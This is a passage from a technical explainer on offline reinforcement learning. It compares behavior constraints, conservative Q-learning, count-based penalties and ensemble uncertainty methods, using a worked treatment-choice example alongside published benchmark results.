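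$$\pi(a) \;\propto\; \beta(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\alpha}$$

In the example, the rare treatment starts with odds of 2 to 98. At α = 0.1, its advantage of 0.4 multiplies the odds by e⁴, or about 55, so 53% of patients get it. At α = 1, 3% do. The third treatment is never chosen because β gives it zero probability. But a real system has to estimate β, and a smooth estimate gives untried actions a small positive probability.

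Wu and colleagues trained on five datasets for each of four simulated robots. They compared MMD, KL and the Wasserstein distance and found none consistently better. Two measures designed for support matching brought no clear benefit. Putting the penalty into the training target helped slightly in most cases. BCQ was always clearly worse than the best penalty method, even after they tried five values of Φ.

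In one study, BEAR almost never satisfied its own constraint at the recommended threshold. The weight on the constraint kept growing during training, so in practice BEAR was applying a heavy penalty.

This conflicts with Kumar and colleagues, who found that KL did worse than MMD on data from a half-trained policy. Wu and colleagues warn that KL looks worse than it is when it reuses settings tuned for MMD. But Kumar and colleagues also tuned KL separately and still found it worse, so tuning probably doesn't fully explain the gap. Wu and colleagues suggest that noisy robot data vary more in the states visited than in the actions taken in any one state, so the two kinds of constraint would differ little. They expected the distinction to matter more in bandits and small problems, and the treatment example is one of those.

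Both groups judged policies by running them in the simulator, and Wu and colleagues used those scores to pick the penalty strength and learning rate. A hospital couldn't test policies that way. Wu and colleagues checked whether the learned Q-values could guide the choice instead, but found them a poor indicator of performance.

*BRAC+* (2021) proves that, under mild assumptions, Q-values can diverge even when the policy is penalized for straying from the data. It adds a further penalty during training to prevent this.

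### One extra term

Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the idea to a single line of code. They took TD3, a successor to DDPG, and added a squared-error term that rewards copying the recorded action *a*:

$$\max_\pi \;\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{B}}\Big[\lambda\, Q(s,\pi(s)) - \big(\pi(s)-a\big)^2\Big], \qquad \lambda = \frac{2.5}{\text{average } |Q(s,a)|}$$

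The only other change in TD3+BC ("BC" stands for behavior cloning, or copying) is to rescale the state measurements. Because λ, the weight on the Q-value, is divided by the average Q-value, multiplying all rewards by ten doesn't change the balance between copying and seeking high Q-values. Adding ten to every reward, however, would make λ much smaller and push the policy towards copying.

Whether TD3+BC favors the rare treatment depends on how different it is from the standard one. Suppose the treatments are doses on a scale from −1 to 1. The average Q-value is 0.508, so λ is about 4.9, and switching everyone to the rare dose raises the weighted Q-value by 4.9 × 0.4, or about 2. If the doses are 1 apart, the switch adds only 0.96 to the copying penalty, so the rare dose scores higher overall. The standard dose scores higher if they are at opposite ends of the scale, because the switch then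 adds 3.84. The policy could also settle on a dose in between that no patient received, because squared error alone is smallest at the average of the recorded actions.

Fujimoto and Gu tested TD3+BC on 15 datasets, five for each of three simulated robots. They scored each result on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is an expert. TD3+BC totaled 979 across the datasets, about the same as the best of the more complicated methods they ran, while copying totaled 595. Changing the constant from 2.5 to 2 or 3 made almost no difference, but at 1 or 4 performance fell on some datasets.

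### Counting records

The threshold ε in BEAR's theory is a frequency, so it doesn't depend on how much data there is. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, by Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), uses counts instead. Their method, SPIBB, sets a minimum number of records *N*_min. Wherever a state-action pair has fewer, the new policy keeps the behavior policy's probability:

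$$\pi(a|s) = \beta(a|s) \quad \text{if } N(s,a) < N_{\min}$$

The remaining probability goes to the well-recorded action with the highest estimated value. "Bootstrapping" here means falling back on the old policy, not training on other estimates. With high probability, any loss in performance relative to the old policy stays within a margin that shrinks as *N*_min grows.

With *N*_min at 10, the 20 records are enough and every patient gets the rare treatment. With *N*_min at 50, 2% do, as before. If the hospital collects ten times as many records in the same proportions, the count rises to 200, which is above both thresholds, whereas a frequency threshold of 5% would still exclude the treatment. SPIBB also does well on the 21-arm bandit, where the twenty poor arms keep their combined 2% and the good arm gets the other 98%.

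The drawback is that a program can only count records if states and actions repeat. Kumar and colleagues point out that the SPIBB paper did not test the method on high-dimensional control tasks.

### Learning without asking about unseen actions

All these methods still compute Q-values for actions the learned policy proposes, and those can lie outside the data. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021) avoided this in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*. Their method, IQL, trains a second network, V(*s*), to estimate what a good recorded action is worth in state *s*. The target for Q becomes *r* + γV(*s′*), which contains no action at all. V itself minimizes a lopsided squared error over recorded pairs:

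$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{B}}\Big[\,w_\tau \,\big(Q(s,a)-V(s)\big)^2\Big], \qquad w_\tau = \begin{cases}\tau & \text{if } Q(s,a) \ge V(s)\\ 1-\tau & \text{if } Q(s,a) < V(s)\end{cases}$$

At τ = 0.5, V is the ordinary average over recorded actions, which is 0.508 in the example. At τ = 0.9, a recorded action with a value above V counts nine times as much as one equally far below it, and V rises to 0.56. At τ = 0.99, V is 0.77, and as τ approaches 1, it approaches 0.9, the value of the best recorded action. The calculation uses only recorded actions, so it excludes the 95% estimate for the untried treatment.

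IQL still trains Q with ordinary squared error, so Q averages over the states that can follow an action. Without this averaging, IQL would overvalue actions that turned out well by luck. In continuous problems, where each state has only one recorded action, V's estimate has to draw on actions from similar states, so IQL still relies on the network to generalize.

IQL gets its policy by copying the recorded actions, weighting each one by *e* raised to *w*(Q − V) so that better actions count more. This produces the same form of policy as the KL penalty, with *w* in place of 1/α. The table compares the methods on the treatment example, assuming exact Q-values.

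| Rule | Patients given the rare treatment | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the data | 2% | 0.51 |
| BCQ, 10 candidates | 18% | 0.57 |
| BCQ, 100 candidates | 87% | 0.85 |
| KL penalty, α = 1 | 3% | 0.51 |
| KL penalty, α = 0.1 | 53% | 0.71 |
| Support constraint, ε = 0.05 | 0% | 0.50 |
| Support constraint, ε = 0.01 | 100% | 0.90 |
| SPIBB, at least 50 records | 2% | 0.51 |
| SPIBB, at least 10 records | 100% | 0.90 |
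| IQL, *w* = 10 | 53% | 0.71 |

The settings matter at least as much as the choice of method.

### Does the policy inherit the data's limits?

The main objection to all these methods is that a policy tied to the data can't be much better than whoever produced them. *Uncertainty Weighted Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* raises a version of this objection to BEAR, arguing that its constraint stops the Q-function from learning to generalize beyond the dataset. TD3+BC's results on random data fit the objection. The method scored 10, 11 and 1 on the three robots, while copying the data scored 2, 10 and 1.

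The objection is weaker on better data. With data from a half-trained Hopper policy, copying scored 30 and TD3+BC scored 99.5. The data apparently contain enough good moments for a policy to combine into near-expert performance, even with a term that pulls it towards the average recorded action. Support constraints and in-sample methods like IQL restrict the policy even less, since they can favor a rare action without relying on untried ones.

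They can't remove it. If the third treatment cured 95% of patients, none of these methods would be designed to find it. A frequency threshold can also exclude a recorded action permanently, so a method that uses one may miss the best policy even with infinite data. A constraint based on frequency also treats the rare treatment and the twenty lucky arms alike, because each group makes up about 2% of its dataset. Telling them apart requires the number of records behind each action, which is 20 for the rare treatment and one for each arm.

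## How does conservative Q-learning lower the value of unfamiliar actions?

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) changes the Q-values and lets the policy maximize them freely, whereas behavior constraints restrict what the policy may do. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method a year after Kumar's work on BEAR. CQL adds about 20 lines of code to a standard algorithm and needs no separate model of the behavior policy, which is hard to estimate when many people or programs produced the data.

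### Lowering the estimates

Ordinary Q-learning minimizes the squared difference between Q and its target, written *y* here. CQL starts by adding a penalty on the Q-values themselves:

$$\min_Q \;\; \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{B},\,a\sim\mu}\big[Q(s,a)\big] + \tfrac12\, \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{B}}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-y(s,a)\big)^2\Big]$$

The distribution μ determines which actions the penalty pushes down, and α determines how hard. For a single state with its Q-values in a table, setting the derivative to zero gives

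$$Q(a) = y(a) - \alpha\,\frac{\mu(a)}{\beta(a)}$$

where β is again the behavior policy. The division by β comes from the squared error. Every record of an action pulls its estimate back towards the target, so the estimate for a common action barely moves, while the estimate for a rare one moves a lot. If an action has no records, nothing holds its value up and the penalty pushes it down without limit, unless the program clamps Q-values to a fixed range.

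Suppose 90% of patients in some state got a common treatment and half of them recovered, while 10% got a rare treatment and 90% of them recovered. If μ puts equal weight on both treatments and α is 0.1, the penalty lowers the estimated value of the common treatment by 0.056, to 0.444, and that of the rare one by 0.5, to 0.4.

### Raising the recorded actions

The penalty lowers every estimate, including well-supported ones. Kumar and colleagues therefore added a term that rewards high Q-values on recorded actions:

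$$\min_Q \;\; \alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{B},\,a\sim\mu}\big[Q(s,a)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{B}}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big) + \tfrac12\, \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{B}}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-y(s,a)\big)^2\Big]$$

The one-step solution becomes

$$Q(a) = y(a) - \alpha\left(\frac{\mu(a)}{\beta(a)} - 1\right)$$

The common treatment's value now rises by 0.044 to 0.544, and the rare one's falls by 0.4 to 0.5. The policy therefore prefers the common treatment, even though the rare one had the better record. With α at 0.05, the changes are half as large and the policy still prefers the rare treatment, whose value is 0.7 compared with 0.522 for the common one.

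When Q-values are stored in a table, the new term raises both treatments by the same amount, 0.1. It pushes the common treatment's value up more strongly, but the fitting error for that treatment also carries more weight because it appears more often in the data, and the two effects cancel. The term therefore doesn't change how recorded actions rank within a state, but it does keep values from falling over many steps. Without it, every backup would subtract another α, and bootstrapping would add these up to α/(1 − γ), which is 10 when α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99.

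The deduction depends on an action's share of the data, not on its number of records. The rare treatment loses 0.4 whether it has 1 record out of 10 or 1,000 out of 10,000, although the Hoeffding margin from the two-drug example would fall from 1.36 in the first case to 0.043 in the second. The spread of the rewards doesn't affect the deduction either. At the same α and share of the data, a treatment that always yields 0.9 gets the same deduction as one that yields 1 nine times in ten and 0 otherwise.

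Kumar and colleagues describe a variant that divides by a count instead of the share. Its deduction is α(μ − β)/*n*, where *n* is the number of records for that state and action, so at fixed α it shrinks toward zero as data accumulate. Their experiments use the version based on shares.

### Penalizing what the policy prefers

A fixed μ would leave an opening for the policy. If μ put all its weight on the common treatment, the rare one would escape the penalty and rise from 0.9 to 1.0. CQL therefore lets μ follow the current Q-values. It uses the μ that makes the penalty largest, with a bonus for spreading the weight over many actions. The solution makes μ(*a*) proportional to *e* raised to Q(*a*), and the objective becomes

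$$\min_Q \;\; \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{B}}\Big[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\beta}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big] + \tfrac12\, \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{B}}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-y(s,a)\big)^2\Big]$$

The log-sum-exp term is a smooth version of the maximum. For three actions with values 5, 1 and 1, it is 5.04, and 96% of the downward push falls on the action with value 5. If that action appears often in the data, the data keep its value high. If its high value is mostly extrapolation, the value falls, and the push shifts to whichever action is then highest. CQL therefore directly counteracts the optimizer's tendency to pick overestimated actions.

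With a short list of actions, a program can compute the sum exactly. For continuous actions, Kumar and colleagues estimated it from 10 random actions and 10 actions from the current policy. This estimate becomes noisy when there are many joints to control, so for a simulated robot hand they also tried a version that weights actions by the previous policy, and found that it trained more stably.

### A bound on the average

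Kumar and colleagues proved their main guarantees for Q-values stored in a table. They assumed that rewards are bounded and that the rewards and transitions estimated from the data approach the true ones at the usual rate of 1/√*n*.

Theorem 3.1 covers the version with only the downward penalty and assumes that the data contain every action that μ penalizes. It shows that if α is large enough to outweigh the sampling error, then with high probability no learned Q-value in a recorded state is above the true value.

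Theorem 3.2 adds the raising term and sets μ equal to the policy π under evaluation. With a large enough α, the policy's estimated average value in each recorded state is then, with high probability, no higher than its true value. For a single step the bound is

$$\hat V(s) \;\le\; V(s) \;-\; \alpha \sum_a \pi(a|s)\left(\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\beta(a|s)} - 1\right) \;+\; \frac{C}{\sqrt{n(s)}}$$

where *n*(*s*) is the number of records in the state, and C depends on the reward limit and the required confidence. Over many steps, both the deduction and the error accumulate.

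CQL bounds a policy's average value, which is a weaker guarantee than bounding the value of every action. Suppose a policy gives each treatment to half the patients. CQL estimates its value at 0.522, below the true value of 0.7. But CQL estimates the common treatment at 0.544 when its true value is 0.5, so anyone who used the same Q-values to judge a different policy, such as always giving the common treatment, would overestimate it. Kumar and colleagues accept the weaker bound because the algorithm only needs the value of its own policy, and bounding every action separately would make the estimates lower than necessary.

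The required α falls with more data. If we set C to 1 for illustration, α must be at least 0.18 with 10 records in the state, but only 0.018 with 1,000. The required α also depends on the policy. If the policy matches the behavior policy exactly, the deduction is zero, so no α can offset the sampling error.

Theorem 3.2 applies to a fixed policy, but the policy keeps changing during training. Another theorem extends the bound to policies that change slowly relative to the Q-values, so Kumar and colleagues set the policy's learning rate to a tenth of the Q-network's in their robot experiments. They also extended the bound to linear models and, under a simplifying approximation, to neural networks, but left a rigorous analysis of deep networks to future work.

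### A behavior penalty in disguise

The sum in Theorem 3.2 can be rewritten as

$$\sum_a \pi(a|s)\left(\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\beta(a|s)}-1\right) = \sum_a \frac{\pi(a|s)^2}{\beta(a|s)} - 1 = \sum_a \frac{\big(\pi(a|s)-\beta(a|s)\big)^2}{\beta(a|s)}$$

*Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Shao and colleagues, 2021) identifies the last expression as the Pearson chi-squared divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. It is zero only if the two policies are identical. By Theorem 3.5 in the CQL paper, choosing the policy with the best CQL value is equivalent to maximizing the return in the environment that the dataset implies, minus α times the discounted sum of this divergence over future steps. So when values are stored in a table, CQL acts as a behavior constraint even though it doesn't include one explicitly.

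For a single state, the best policy under this penalty has a simple form, as long as no probability comes out negative:

$$\pi(a) = \beta(a)\left(1 + \frac{Q(a)-\bar Q}{2\alpha}\right)$$

Here Q is the estimate before the penalty, and Q̄ is its average over the recorded actions. In the previous section's example, where the rare treatment made up 2% of the records, this policy gives it to 6% of patients at α = 0.1 and 41% at α = 0.01. With a KL penalty at α = 0.1, the share is 53%. The KL penalty restrains the policy less because switching everyone to the rare treatment produces a KL divergence of only 3.9, compared with a chi-squared divergence of 49. Chi-squared grows in proportion to 1/β, while KL grows only with its logarithm.

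Theorem 3.6 compares the resulting policy with the behavior policy. It again assumes bounded rewards and well-behaved sampling error, and it applies to the policy that maximizes the penalized return exactly. With high probability, that policy's true return is at least the behavior policy's return minus a margin ζ. This margin is a sampling error term minus the policy's improvement over the behavior policy in the environment estimated from the dataset. The error term shrinks with the square root of the number of records per state and grows with the number of actions and the policy's distance from the behavior policy. If the improvement is larger than the error term, ζ is negative and the policy is provably better than the behavior policy.

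A suitable α makes this possible, and α can be smaller when there is more data. But part of the error is multiplied by 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 at γ = 0.99, so a useful guarantee for long tasks could require a very large dataset. Kumar and colleagues note that SPIBB's guarantee depends on task length in a similar way.

### The 2020 results

Kumar and colleagues tested CQL on D4RL, a public collection of offline datasets, using four random seeds. The table shows some of the scores, on the same random-to-expert scale as the TD3+BC scores. "Best other method" is the highest score among BEAR, two versions of BRAC, and SAC, a standard online algorithm with no safeguards for offline learning.

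| Dataset | Copying | Best other method | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| walker2d-random-expert | 0.7 | 2.7 | 91.1 |
| hopper-random-expert | 10.1 | 11.1 | 110.5 |
| halfcheetah-random-expert | 1.3 | 53.0 | 92.5 |
| hopper-mixed | 11.8 | 25.3 | 48.6 |
| antmaze-medium-play | 0.0 | 0.0 | 61.2 |
| walker2d-medium | 6.6 | 81.3 | 79.2 |
| hopper-expert | 109.0 | 110.3 | 109.9 |
| hopper-medium-expert | 111.9 | 4.0 | 111.0 |
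| pen-cloned | 56.9 | 26.5 | 39.2 |

CQL's largest gains were on datasets that combine several policies, such as "random-expert". On data from a single policy, it usually performed about as well as the best earlier method. The difference could be because the earlier offline methods had to model the behavior policy, but the experiments didn't isolate that factor.

Copying did as well as CQL on hopper-expert and hopper-medium-expert, and clearly better on pen-cloned. CQL also scored close to zero on several other robot-hand tasks, so being the best method there meant little. The published table has the same five competitor scores for walker2d-mixed and walker2d-medium-expert, which suggests a transcription error in at least one row. CQL's reported lead of 98.7 to 11.3 on walker2d-medium-expert is therefore unreliable.

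Kumar and colleagues tested CQL on five Atari games, using small fractions of the data recorded while an online agent was learning to play. With 1% of the data, CQL scored 14,012 on Q\*bert, against 384 for the better of two earlier algorithms, and 61 against 11 on Breakout. With 10%, it still scored higher on three of the games but lower on Seaquest and Asterix. The experimenters themselves increased the pessimism when data were scarcer, setting α to 4 with 1% of the data and to 1 with 10%.

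*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* also checks whether CQL underestimates value, by comparing the policy's predicted value with the return it actually earned. The table gives predicted minus actual value on three Hopper datasets, so a positive number is an overestimate.

| Dataset | CQL | CQL without the raising term | Lowest of 20 networks | BEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
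| hopper-medium-expert | −43 | −151 | +24,050 | +66 |
| hopper-mixed | −11 | −23 | +2,470 | +1,399 |
| hopper-medium | −7 | −157 | +885,000 | +4 |

CQL was the only published method in the comparison that underestimated its policy's value on all three datasets. The version without the raising term underestimated by more and achieved lower returns on all three, though the difference in return on hopper-medium-expert was under 1%. These results are averages on one simulated robot, so they support the bound on a policy's average value but don't show whether CQL underestimates the value of individual actions.

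Another test compared the highest Q-value among random actions with the Q-value of the recorded action. On expert Hopper data, BEAR's Q-value was higher for the random action, and the gap grew during training until the policy deteriorated. CQL's Q-value was generally higher for the recorded action.

### How large should α be?

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives 1 to 10 as a common range for a fixed α. No single value can suit every task, because the deduction is in units of reward. If a recovery earned a reward of 100 instead of 1, a deduction of 0.4 would hardly matter.

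Kumar and colleagues mostly let the program adjust α on the robot tasks. They set a threshold τ for the gap between the log-sum-exp term and the average Q-value of recorded actions. α rises when the gap exceeds τ and falls towards zero when the gap is smaller. On one maze task, adjusting α this way raised the success rate to 53%, from 21% with α fixed at 5.

Someone still has to choose τ. At τ = 2, α sometimes climbed into the millions and Q-values fell to around minus one million. At τ = 10, CQL failed to prevent overestimation in several cases with human demonstrations, and Q-values diverged above one million. Setting τ to 5 worked for those datasets. Kumar and colleagues could see these failures in the predicted Q-values without running the policy. A hospital could check its Q-values the same way, but plausible Q-values don't show that the policy is good.

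Too much pessimism can also keep the policy close to mediocre data. Zhang and colleagues mixed random and expert data for two simulated robots in datasets of a million steps each, raising the random share from 50% to 90%. CQL's performance fell as the random share grew, even though the last dataset contained 100,000 expert steps. We would expect this from the chi-squared penalty. If the expert's actions don't overlap with the random ones, a policy that follows the expert has a divergence of 1 when expert data makes up 50% of the dataset and 9 when it makes up 10%. But there were also fewer expert steps to learn from, so the penalty may not explain the whole decline.

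Zhang and colleagues proposed multiplying the raising term in each state by 1 + δ, where δ is the smaller of the chi-squared divergence and a chosen cap. This brings the estimated value closer to the true one. But when the divergence is below the cap, it also cancels the entire deduction from the policy's average value, leaving nothing to offset sampling error. They also grouped similar records and sampled the rare groups more often, so expert steps have more influence on training.

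Later work also found that the strength of the penalty matters. In *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Oh (2026) varied the penalty weight α on data from a simulated two-legged robot and found CQL highly sensitive to it. *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar test of a conservative penalty in a different kind of method. On two of three tasks, performance was noticeably worse with a weight of 5 than with 0.5 or 1. The third task was less sensitive to the weight.

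### Cal-QL and other repairs

Low Q-values cause a problem when a policy trained offline continues learning online. Suppose a good action is worth 80 but CQL estimates it at 30. The agent then tries a poor action and learns that it is worth 50. The poor action now looks better, so the policy switches to it, and performance drops until new data correct the old estimates.

Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues observed this in *Cal-QL* (2023) on a simulated task in which a robot picks up an object. CQL's performance fell when online training began and recovered while the Q-values rose to their true range.

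Their remedy, calibrated Q-learning or Cal-QL, stops the downward push once a Q-value falls below the value of a reference policy. In practice the reference is the behavior policy, whose value V^β(*s*) they estimate from the total rewards recorded after each state. This takes no bootstrapping. Only one line of CQL changes, with the difference between the two averages becoming

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{B},\,a\sim\pi}\Big[\max\big(Q(s,a),\, V^{\beta}(s)\big)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{B}}\big[Q(s,a)\big]$$

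In the example with a 90/10 split, the behavior policy's value is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.54. CQL lowered the rare treatment's estimated value to 0.5, but Cal-QL stops at 0.54. The common treatment's estimate stays at 0.544. A policy that uses both equally therefore has an estimated value of 0.542. This is still below its true value of 0.7, but no longer below the value of the doctors' existing practice. Nakamoto and colleagues call such estimates *calibrated*.

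Across 11 tasks, online training raised Cal-QL's average score from 44 to 90, and CQL's from 42 to 71. Regret, the average shortfall from the best possible performance during online training, was 0.22 for Cal-QL and 0.41 for CQL, where 1 is the worst possible. On the pen task, CQL's score fell from 55 to 13, while Cal-QL's rose from 79 to 99. With CQL's penalty switched off at the start of online training, the average score fell from 42 to 29.

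Cal-QL's average score before online training was almost the same as CQL's, so it offers little benefit to someone who will never collect new data. Cal-QL helped most with narrow datasets. With diverse data, CQL's estimates were often already above the reference value, and the two methods behaved alike. Kim and Oh confirmed that Cal-QL avoids the initial drop, but found that it then improved slowly.

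Kim and Oh's method, CPQL, keeps CQL's penalty but changes the target to use rewards from up to five consecutive recorded steps. This pulls the estimates towards the behavior policy's value and makes a smaller α sufficient. On 15 simulated-robot datasets, CPQL's scores totaled 1,252, compared with 1,010 for CQL and between 1,121 and 1,194 for three other modifications of CQL. One of those, EPQ, applies the penalty selectively to states where the data cover too few actions. On one maze dataset, however, CPQL scored 69 and CQL 84, and Kim and Oh warn that using several recorded steps can hurt when the data are poor. Newer methods still build on CQL, including *ANCHOR* (2026), which also continues training online.

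## Can the learner measure its own uncertainty and subtract it?

Most behavior constraints, and CQL in its usual form, depend on an action's share of the data, so they handle a rare treatment with 20 records the same way as each of twenty bandit arms with one record apiece. A deduction based on the number of records distinguishes the two cases.

An average of *n* independent outcomes has a standard error of σ/√*n*, where σ is the standard deviation of a single outcome. If a program deducts three standard errors from every average, each poor arm in the 21-arm bandit loses 3 and the good arm loses about 0.09. The program then picks a wrong arm in about 0.7% of datasets, compared with 99.9% for the greedy program. In the treatment example, with σ at 0.5 (the largest possible value for a yes-or-no outcome), the same deduction lowers the rare treatment's average from 0.90 to 0.56 and the standard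 treatment's from 0.50 to 0.45, so the program still gives everyone the rare treatment.

### Counts over many steps

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, derived a count penalty for problems with many steps. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, values lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), and Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of

$$u(s,a) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\min\left(\sqrt{\frac{1}{2\,n(s,a)}\ln\frac{2\,|S||A|}{\delta}},\; 1\right)$$

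|S||A| is the number of state-action pairs, and it appears because the margins have to hold for all pairs at once. For a problem the size of the diuretic study, with 60 states and two actions, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.99 give a margin of 65 with 10 records and 6.5 with 1,000, on a scale from 0 to 100. With four records or fewer, the margin is the full 100.

The algorithm subtracts α*u* at every step, with α between 0 and 1, so the deductions add up just as rewards do. With α = 1 and 1,000 records per pair, the total deduction could reach 650 on a scale that ends at 100. Keeping it below 10 could take about 4.2 million records of every pair. Buckman and colleagues point to tighter inequalities, such as ones that use the observed variance of the outcomes. The basic version is mainly useful for showing how the deduction should change as data accumulate.

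### Uncertainty or distance from the data?

Buckman and colleagues compared this *uncertainty-aware* pessimism with *proximal* pessimism, which penalizes a policy for differing from the data. Their proximal penalty at each step is

$$\alpha\,\frac{\text{TV}(\pi,\beta)}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is the amount of probability that the new policy moves from some actions to others. The number of records doesn't appear in it.

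The treatment example has a single step, so γ is 0. Giving the rare treatment to everyone instead of 2% of patients moves 98% of the probability, which raises the recovery rate by 0.98 × 0.4 but adds a penalty of 0.98α. If α is above 0.4, the policy copies the doctors whether the hospital has 1,000 records or a billion. A proximal method can therefore miss the best policy even with infinite data, while a count penalty shrinks to zero as the data grows. The proximal penalty is stricter in longer problems. Buckman and colleagues note that it reduces to plain imitation once α reaches 1 − γ, which is only 0.01 at γ = 0.99.

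They also showed that the proximal penalty is a special case of the uncertainty-aware one, in which the learner assumes the largest possible uncertainty about every action, however often the data contain it. Any better estimate of uncertainty gives a smaller penalty that is still safe. This argument doesn't apply to every method that stays near the data. They list SPIBB among the methods that resemble proximal ones, but SPIBB's cutoff is a count, so with enough data every action the doctors ever take passes it.

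Their experiments on a small gridworld agreed with the theory. In one, they used 2,000 recorded steps and varied the policy that collected them, from random to optimal. In another, they varied the amount of data from a single step to 200,000. The uncertainty-aware method did best and approached optimal performance as the amount of data grew. The proximal method did somewhat better than imitation but leveled off.

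They then trained neural networks on 500,000 steps from each of four simplified Atari games, varying the policy that collected the data from near-optimal to random. A method with no pessimism did well on random data and badly on near-optimal data. Imitation did better the closer the data policy was to optimal. The pessimistic method matched the data policy when that policy was near-optimal and improved on it somewhat when it was more random. It did poorly on Freeway, where it barely beat imitation even though the method with no pessimism was close to optimal on partly random data.

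Buckman and colleagues presumably used the proximal method as the pessimistic one in the Atari test, since they held that nobody yet knew how to compute a valid uncertainty for a neural network. Their evidence that uncertainty-aware methods beat proximal ones therefore comes from the gridworld. They still expected better uncertainty estimates to make proximal methods obsolete.

### Ensembles in place of counts

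Counts are a poor measure of uncertainty in a neural network because training on one state-action pair also changes the estimates for others. The usual substitute is an *ensemble*, a set of networks that start from different random coefficients and train on the same data. Their estimates tend to agree where data are plentiful and diverge where data are scarce. A program can subtract a multiple of the estimates' standard deviation from their average, or use the lowest estimate.

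In *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, An, Moon and colleagues (2021) tested the lowest estimate on its own. SAC normally uses the lower of two Q-networks' estimates, and they increased the number of networks to *N*. If the estimates are normally distributed, the lowest is on average about 0.6 standard deviations below the mean with two networks, 1.5 with ten, 2.3 with fifty and 3.0 with 500. These are the same figures as in the optimizer's curse, with the sign reversed. Going from ten networks to 500 only doubles the deduction.

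Across 18 simulated-robot datasets, this method, SAC-N, scored 84.5 on average, compared with 73.7 for CQL and 16.2 for ordinary SAC. Its actions also differed more from the recorded ones than CQL's did. But it needed 200 to 500 networks on the hopper tasks, although five or fewer were enough for datasets that recorded an agent's whole training history.

An and colleagues traced the need for so many networks to estimates that slope the same way. Suppose all ten networks give a recorded action the value 50, and each estimate rises by 1 for every unit of extra force in one joint. With two extra units of force, all ten estimates are 52, so taking the lowest deducts nothing. If the slopes instead averaged 1 with a standard deviation of 1, the lowest estimate would be about 49.

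Their second method, EDAC, adds a training term that penalizes the networks for having similar slopes at recorded actions. It scored 85.2 with fewer than 50 networks on the hopper tasks. It helped most on a small dataset of human pen-turning demonstrations (5,000 steps), where it scored 52 and SAC-N scored 10. EDAC also trained faster than CQL because a graphics processor can run the networks in parallel. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes the large ensemble as a common drawback of SAC-N.

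### Training on actions outside the data

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Pessimistic Bootstrapping for Uncertainty-Driven Offline Reinforcement Learning*, connected ensembles to counts. If a program keeps values in a table and the noise is normal, the spread of plausible values for an action with *n* records is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n+\lambda}}$$

where λ expresses how strong the program's beliefs were before it saw any data. With λ at 1, the spread is 1 with no records, 0.30 with 10 and 0.03 with 1,000. It has the same form as the penalty in pessimistic value iteration, a method from the theoretical literature. An ensemble only estimates this spread.

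Their algorithm, PBRL, trains network *k* on the target

$$r + \gamma\big(Q^k(s',a') - c\,U(s',a')\big)$$

where U is the standard deviation across the ensemble and *c* is a weight. This deduction alone did not control the estimates for unseen actions. PBRL therefore also takes recorded states, lets the current policy choose actions in them, and trains each network towards its own estimate minus a multiple of U.

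That extra target contains no recorded outcome. In a table, it would repeatedly lower the value of an unrecorded action until the value reached the floor of zero that Bai and colleagues imposed. In a neural network, nearby recorded actions can keep the value higher. Bai and colleagues start by subtracting a large multiple of the uncertainty, then reduce the multiple as training goes on and the estimates improve. When they instead used a target of zero for all sampled actions, the values became too low and performance suffered.

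PBRL worked reasonably well with six or more networks, far fewer than SAC-N needed on hopper. Its average score on 15 datasets was 74, or 77 when each network included a fixed random part to keep the ensemble diverse. CQL and TD3+BC both averaged about 67 in the same comparison. On data from a simulated two-legged robot, the ensemble's spread was smallest for recorded actions, slightly larger after a little added noise, and large for random actions. The spread was less reliable early in training, when PBRL lagged behind CQL and TD3+BC.

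### Shared and independent targets

In SAC-N and EDAC, all the networks train on the same lowered target. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, found that this common design can raise estimates instead of lowering them. They compared two targets:

$$\text{shared:}\quad r + \gamma\big(\text{mean}_j\, Q^j(s',a') - \text{spread}_j\, Q^j(s',a')\big) \qquad\qquad \text{independent:}\quad r + \gamma\, Q^i(s',a')$$

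With independent targets, each network trains on its own estimates, and the program subtracts the spread only when it uses the finished values.

Deducting from the targets can raise an estimate outside the data, as a straight-line fit shows. Suppose the targets are 10 at *x* = 0 and 10 at *x* = 1, so the fitted line gives 10 at *x* = 2. If we deduct 3 from the first target and 1 from the second, the line passes through 7 and 9 and gives 11 at *x* = 2. With shared targets, every deduction passes through this kind of fit many times.

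Ghasemipour and colleagues proved that, for very wide networks, shared targets can produce such a bonus but independent targets can't. They then ran 1,000 simulations of a small random problem, and in 221 of them the supposed lower bound was above the unpenalized estimate for at least one action. For independent targets, the proof guarantees only that the final estimate is below the ensemble's average, which can itself be too high.

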